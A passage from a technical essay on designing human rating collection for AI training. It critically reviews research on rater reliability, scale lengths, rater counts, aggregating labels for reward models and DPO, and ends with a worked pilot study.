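It isn't clear that knowing who gave each rating produced this gain. The method classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% for simple averaging, so it also discarded many more disputed pairs. It improved DPO by a similar amount on HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify raters, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone in the same position in the list of judgements as one person. A fairer control would drop the same number of pairs, choosing those with the most evenly split votes.

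The reliability scores require careful interpretation. Each score averages a rater's accuracy over the three possible answers, so someone who is right about every clear pair but never calls a tie scores only 0.67. Huang and colleagues also found that the lowest scores on MultiPref belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs.

### When the unreliable rater is a minority

These methods assume that each pair has one true answer, so they can treat an unusual preference as carelessness. Suppose a fifth of raters like short answers, the rest like long ones, and length decides half of the pairs, while everyone agrees on the other half. A rater who likes short answers matches the estimated truth half the time and gets a reliability of 0.50. At that value, RE-PO's $w$ equals the model's $p$, and the rater's labels have no influence, even on pairs where length didn't matter. If length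 decided three-quarters of the pairs, the rater's reliability would be 0.25, and the method would count each of their choices as evidence for the other answer.

Mistaking different preferences for carelessness is a practical concern for MultiPref, where Zhang, Wang and colleagues attributed most disagreements to preferences and found that length was the most common apparent cause. Cao and colleagues report that RE-PO gave low reliability to a sizeable minority of MultiPref's raters, but the estimates can't show whether these people were careless or wanted something different. Higher win rates can't show this either, because an AI judge that shares the majority's taste would reward a model for ignoring everyone else.

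Hidden repeats can help to distinguish inconsistent raters from those who consistently disagree with the majority, so a developer could judge reliability by how often raters agree with themselves instead of with the majority. Even this can favour one side. Ghafouri and colleagues found that their more consistent raters were also harsher, which may explain some of the 18.6% of harm verdicts they reported as reversed.

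## How many scale points and how many raters should a training dataset use?

Before collecting ratings, a developer has to decide how many points the scale will have and how many people will rate each output. Few researchers have trained models on ratings from scales of different lengths, and most of those who did used simulated raters or converted existing ratings from a long scale to a shorter one.

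### Rounding does less harm than noise

Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, trained translation systems on simulated ratings, one per translation. They treated each translation's BLEU score as its true quality, then distorted that score in three ways before the system saw it:

| Distortion | How they simulated it | Effect on the improvement from training |
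|---|---|---|
| Coarse scale | Rounded scores to between 2 and 11 levels | None with six levels or more, growing losses below that |
| Random error | Copied the spread of real crowd ratings | About 30% smaller |
| Harsh or lenient raters | Raised scores to a power | Under 10% smaller for most settings, up to 35% for the harshest |

The random error came from crowd workers' ratings of 7,200 translations. These ratings varied so much that one person could easily give a 20 or an 80 to a translation that averaged 50 out of 100. Error with a fifth of that variance did no harm. The harshest simulated rater turned a score of 0.3 into 0.008, which made mediocre translations look almost as bad as terrible ones.

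Random error was the most damaging of the three. Averaging independent ratings from five raters would cut the variance to the harmless level, but the same budget would then cover only a fifth as many translations.

This simulation doesn't show whether people rate more consistently with fewer options. Nguyen and colleagues applied each distortion separately, so shortening the scale never made the simulated rater more consistent. The systems were also small by modern standards and learned directly from the ratings, without a reward model.

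### Turning categories into rewards

Human ratings come as categories such as "bad", "ok" and "good", so training a reward model on them requires deciding what range of reward each category covers. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sets these ranges by how often the rater uses each category. Suppose a rater watches 100 clips of a simulated robot and calls 20 bad, 50 ok and 30 good. The method ranks the clips by the reward the model currently predicts. It puts the boundary between "bad" and "ok" halfway between the 20th and 21st lowest rewards, and the boundary between "ok" and "good" halfway between the 70th and 71st.

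The clips in the lowest interval need not be the ones that the rater called bad. Training corrects this by adjusting the predicted rewards until clips tend to land in the right intervals. If $R$ is a clip's predicted reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $b_i$ and $b_{i+1}$ are the boundaries of category $i$, then

$$P(\text{category } i) \propto e^{-k(R-b_i)(R-b_{i+1})}$$

The product in the exponent is negative when the reward lies between a category's two boundaries, so that category gets the highest probability. The constant $k$ controls how concentrated the probabilities are. With five equal intervals and a $k$ of 30, a clip with a reward of 0.5 has a 62% chance of a middle rating, a 19% chance of each neighbouring rating and a 0.5% chance of each extreme rating.

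The boundaries follow the rater's own mix of answers, so a harsh rater who rarely says "good" does little damage as long as the model is trained only on that person's ratings. The method can't help with a rater like Ben, who put everything in one category on the five-point scale.

To find the best number of categories, White and colleagues had one of their team rate clips of a running robot called Cheetah on scales with two to eight categories, with three training runs for each scale. The robot learned better with three to seven categories than with two or eight. They say it did worse with eight because a person can't attach a clear meaning to each of that many categories and so rates less consistently. But they measured how well the robot ran, not how consistent the ratings were. It would also be odd if people could manage seven categories but not eight, and with only three runs per scale,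 the drop could be chance.

White and colleagues got conflicting results when they used simulated raters that never made mistakes. With more rating categories, a robot called Walker learned better, but one called Quadruped learned worse. Human confusion can't explain the Quadruped result, since no humans were involved. White and colleagues suspect it was caused by the way they spaced the categories.

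Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that the categories filled up unevenly. Most ratings happen early in training, when the robot is still flailing about, so the top categories stay nearly empty. They repeated the simulations with different training settings, including the constant $k$. Higher rewards are better:

| Robot | $k$ | Two categories | Six categories |
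|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 1 | 923 | 931 |
| Quadruped | 1 | 149 | 478 |
| Quadruped | 10 | 197 | 381 |
| Cheetah | 0.5 | 372 | 453 |
| Cheetah | 1 | 481 | 413 |

On Quadruped, six categories worked better than two at every value of $k$ that Rose and colleagues tried, the reverse of the earlier result. On Cheetah, changing $k$ from 0.5 to 1 changed which number of categories worked best. The best number in this research seems to depend on the training settings at least as much as on the rater, so "three to seven" is weak support for any particular scale.

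### A five-point scale, shortened afterwards

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to chatbot training. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI answers to prompts about gender. People rated toxicity on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each of the 1,761 answers got about three ratings.

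The researchers then trained seven language models with DPO on three versions of the toxicity ratings, and an AI judge scored the toxicity of the models' new answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change from the untrained models:

| Version of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five points | −0.242 |
| Three points | −0.225 |
| Two points | −0.198 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that five-point scales are 22% more effective than binary ones, but their raters used only the five-point scale. The researchers made the three-point version from those ratings, and left out the neutral ratings to make the two-point version. The experiment therefore shows what a model loses when developers discard detail that raters have already supplied, but not whether the raters would have been more careful or consistent with only two options.

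The shorter versions probably also contained less training data, because DPO learns from pairs in which one answer was rated above the other and can't use ties. If people used all five options equally often, two ratings picked at random would differ 80% of the time. Merging "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree" lowers this to 64%. Dropping the neutral ratings as well leaves only 32% of the original pairs usable, because both ratings must be non-neutral and different. On these assumptions, the two-point models learned from 40% as many pairs as the five-point models and still achieved 82% of the reduction in toxicity.

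The significance tests don't help much either. The paper gives a p-value of 0.0141 for the gap between the five-point and two-point scales, and 0.0140 for the much smaller gap between the five-point and three-point scales, which it calls marginal. One of these p-values is probably a misprint.

### Extra points help only if training uses them

Training often doesn't use all the detail that raters provide. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that the developers of Llama 3 had raters choose among four strengths of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". The developers then trained only on comparisons rated at the top two strengths, and treated those two as the same.

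Liu and colleagues propose keeping every label by turning it into a number $z$ between 0 and 1. On a five-level scale, "better" is 1, "slightly better" is 0.75, a tie is 0.5, and so on down to 0. The training penalty becomes

$$-z \log P(A \text{ preferred}) - (1-z) \log P(B \text{ preferred})$$

which is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty when $z$ is 0 or 1. They prove that finer labels allow a tighter bound on the error from a limited dataset, on one condition: the average label for a pair must equal the share of the population that prefers answer A.

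A finer scale helps because its labels can vary less around the same average. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. Binary labels are 1 for 80% of raters and 0 for the rest, which gives an average of 0.8 and a variance of 0.16. If ties are allowed, and 60% of raters give 1 while 40% give 0.5, the average is still 0.8 but the variance is 0.06. On a five-level scale, if 80% give 0.75 and 20% give 1, the average is again 0.8 and the variance is 0.01.

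Those best cases depend on a demanding condition, that the strength of a rater's preference matches the share of people who agree with her. If two answers are identical except for a typo, everyone may prefer the clean one, but only slightly. The true share is then 1, but the average label is 0.75. Liu and colleagues would fix this by instructing raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that answer. Raters would then have to guess what other people think, which is a different and possibly harder task.

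In their experiments, reward models trained on finer labels were more accurate, and including some ties helped. One set of labels gave the exact share of people who preferred A, which no individual rater could supply, so people presumably didn't rate with each scale.

Llama 2's developers required larger gaps in reward for stronger preferences, and chose the margins (3, 2, 1 and 0) by hand. *Beyond Binary Preferences* instead treats each preference strength as a range of differences in reward between two answers, and learns the boundaries from the data. If raters say "slightly better" for almost anything, that range becomes wide. The resulting models predicted the strength of new preferences to within one level about 85% of the time, although a one-level tolerance is fairly generous on a scale this short.

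How developers combine several people's ratings also affects how much a fine scale helps. For *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025), 39 crowd workers in Thailand answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. The researchers tried to predict how 19 of the workers had answered from the answers of some of the other 20. One method counted the answers and shifted the result towards the overall average. The other used a neural network that could learn each person's habits, such as always answering more negatively than the rest.

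The neural network's advantage over counting grew with the number of scale points. On 11 points, it needed 54% fewer people to predict as well as counting did. On five points it needed 44% fewer, or about 10 people instead of 18, and on two points it needed 17 instead of 18. On a longer scale, a −1 from someone who usually gives −4 is a relatively favorable rating, but on two points both ratings would be a "no".

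When Kagrecha and colleagues used measures closer to reward-model training, the savings fell to 36% on an 11-point scale and 29% on a five-point scale. The network also requires extra ratings for training. In their example with 10,000 items and 20 people rating each one, the total falls by 20%, from 200,000 ratings to 160,000.

The shorter scales here were again derived from the 11-point answers. Everyone also answered every question, so the network had over a thousand answers to learn each person's habits from. A dataset in which each person rates a few dozen outputs would provide far fewer. People were also reporting their own attitudes, which doesn't require checking facts.

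### How reliability grows with the number of raters

Averaging more raters makes up for unreliable individuals, and the Spearman-Brown formula shows how quickly. If a single rater's scores have reliability $r$, error makes up the remaining $1-r$ of their variance. Averaging $k$ raters divides that part by $k$, so the reliability of the average is

$$R_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

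Kreutzer and colleagues' five-point ratings of translations had an alpha of about 0.23, or 0.28 after standardising each rater's scores. The table treats these as the reliability of one rater, and adds the figures for crowd ratings of summaries and of product reviews from earlier sections:

| Ratings | One rater | Three raters | Five raters | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translations | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 14 |
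| Translations, standardised | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 11 |
| Summaries | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 4 |
| Product reviews | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 2 |

Three raters per item, a common choice, are more than enough for the product reviews but leave more noise than signal in the translation scores. Standardising requires no extra ratings and reduces the number of raters needed from 14 to 11. The first few extra raters improve reliability the most. Going from one to three adds 0.24 to the reliability of the raw translation ratings, while going from 11 to 14 adds 0.04.

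The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, so it counts shared biases as quality.

It also assumes that the developer really does average the ratings. Ali and colleagues trained models on the same five-point toxicity ratings combined in five ways:

| How they combined the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating separately | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
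| Most common rating | −0.158 |
| One rating picked at random | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

They take this as evidence that disagreement carries information. It may, but simpler explanations account for much of the pattern. Requiring agreement removes about 85% of the answers, so the model trained on the rest had very little to learn from. Majority voting has a different problem, which is that three people choosing among five options can easily all disagree. If they pick 1, 2 and 4, the tie is broken at random, which is the same as picking one person's rating. The average of those ratings still reflects that most were near the bottom of the scale. Training on averages almost matched training on the full set of ratings with about a third as many labels, so the full set's advantage over the majority vote can't be due only to having more data.

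### More raters or more outputs?

A training dataset rarely needs a reliability of 0.80 for every item, because random errors in different items partly cancel out.

Suppose a developer can pay for 3,000 comparisons, each with a 16% chance of being wrong. She could buy one label each for 3,000 pairs, or three labels each for 1,000 pairs and take the majority, which would be wrong 6.9% of the time. By the earlier formula for closely matched answers, a label with flip rate $e$ is worth $(1-2e)^2$ error-free labels. The 3,000 single labels are worth about 1,390 error-free ones, and the 1,000 majority labels about 740. At a flip rate of 40%, the single labels are still worth more, about 120 error-free labels compared with 88.

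This assumes that new pairs cost nothing to produce. When outputs are expensive, as with an agent that runs for hours, a second rating of an existing output may be a better use of money than a new output. Single labels also leave the noise in the dataset, so they suit developers whose training method tolerates it.

Research on testing models, rather than training them, gives conflicting advice. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) examines whether a repeated study would rank the systems in the same order. For a fixed number of ratings, rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per item than with two ratings per item on half as many documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulates comparisons between two AI models using seven real datasets and finds that results can be more reproducible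 with as many as 100 ratings per item than with fewer ratings per item on more items.

The two papers probably disagree because they measure different things. One compares systems by their average scores, which doesn't require a precise rating of each document. The other uses human responses as the standard for judging a model's answers, so errors on individual items matter. They also matter to a developer who wants a model to predict how opinion divides on a sensitive question, because a single rating gives almost no information about that division.

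The same people usually rate many items, and this raises the number of raters needed. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) repeats this kind of analysis while tracking each rater's behaviour across items. For a dataset of safety ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one measure, and for a toxicity dataset from 9 to 20. If a harsh rater scores 500 items, her harshness affects all 500 scores, and it can be averaged out by adding more raters but not by giving her more items. Even a developer who buys only one label per output should therefore spread the work over many raters instead of giving it all to a few fast ones.

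Choosing the right items can matter more than the number of scale points or raters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a small starting set gave a reward model almost no improvement. But 290,000 comparisons, carefully selected and checked by people and AI models together, were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the human part over about nine months. Each comparison took them 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70.

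At $0.40 each, 20,000 single labels would cost $8,000. Having two more people label a random 5% of the pairs would add $800, and the developer needs that overlap to estimate the flip rate. A test set needs more raters per item than the training data because a wrong label in it distorts every later comparison between models.

### Running a pilot

Published results can narrow down the choice of scale, but agreement varies so much with the task that a small pilot is more useful than another literature review. For example, a developer deciding between five labelled points and a slider for rating the helpfulness of chatbot answers could pilot both.

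1. **Choose 100 answers.** Sixty are ordinary outputs from the model that the developer wants to train. Twenty are answers that an expert has checked and found good, and the last twenty are copies of these with one deliberate flaw, such as a false claim or a missing step. The flaws should be about as subtle as the model's real mistakes.
2. **Recruit 12 raters from the pool that will do the real work.** Everyone uses both scales, with at least a week in between. Half start with the slider and half with the five points, so that practice doesn't favour either scale.
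3. **Shuffle the answers separately for each rater**, and show 20 of the ordinary ones a second time, at least 20 items later. Keep each flawed copy well away from its original.
4. **Record the time for every judgement.**

Each rater makes 120 judgements per scale, so at a minute each the pilot takes 48 hours of paid work. Suppose it gives these results:

| | Five labelled points | Slider |
|---|---|---|
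| Interval alpha, standardised per rater | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correlation between first and repeated scores | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Good answer scored above its flawed copy (ties count half) | 84% | 86% |
| Time per judgement | 55 seconds | 62 seconds |

The table omits exact agreement because that measure favours shorter scales. The third row is the only check on validity. It is also fair to scales of any length, since guessing scores 50% on all of them.

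Reliability and time can be combined by calculating how long it would take to reach a reliability of 0.80 for one answer. By the Spearman-Brown formula, this requires $4(1-r)/r$ raters, where $r$ is the reliability of a single rater. The five-point scale would need 4.7 raters and 258 seconds, while the slider would need 4 raters and 248 seconds. This 4% difference in time is too small to be meaningful in a study of this size. The gap in the third row is no more convincing, because with 240 comparisons per scale its margin of error is about 6 percentage points.

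In this case the developer can choose on other grounds. I would pick labelled points because they are easier to explain to new raters and easier to audit. If the slider's alpha had been 0.60, it would have needed only 165 seconds per answer, about a third less, which would have justified the extra work of explaining and auditing it. The developer should check whether such a gap is due to chance by recalculating it on many random resamples of the raters and answers.

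If a slider has a higher alpha than the other scales but does worse on the measure in the third row, its raters may be agreeing about something other than helpfulness.

The same pilot works for comparisons, but the main thing to watch is time. When White and colleagues had 20 people judge clips of one to two seconds, the raters made 14 good/bad ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. The slowdown could be greater with long answers, because raters have to read two instead of one.

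### Which scale for which job

A two-point scale suits yes-or-no questions of fact, such as whether the code runs, whether the source supports the claim, or whether the reply reveals the user's address. It also suits feedback that users give in passing, because few of them will stop to mark a position on a continuous scale. It works well in checklists too, where the total gives more detail than any single answer. A third level makes sense if it has a clear definition, such as "partly supported". An undefined "neutral" makes it easy for raters to avoid deciding, and DPO-style training may discard those ratings anyway.

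For a single overall judgement of quality, five to seven labelled points are the sensible default. Most raters are imprecise, so rounding their judgements to a scale of this length loses little information, and every point can still have its own label. Five points are enough for rating helpfulness, while seven suit graded comparisons.

A slider depends on more conditions. It is worth using when raters are precise, the outputs are close in quality, each person scores enough items for the developer to standardise their scores, and the training method uses the actual numbers. If the developer only wants to know which of two answers scored higher, a slider still produces fewer ties than a five-point scale, but some answers will score higher only because the rater moved the mouse imprecisely.
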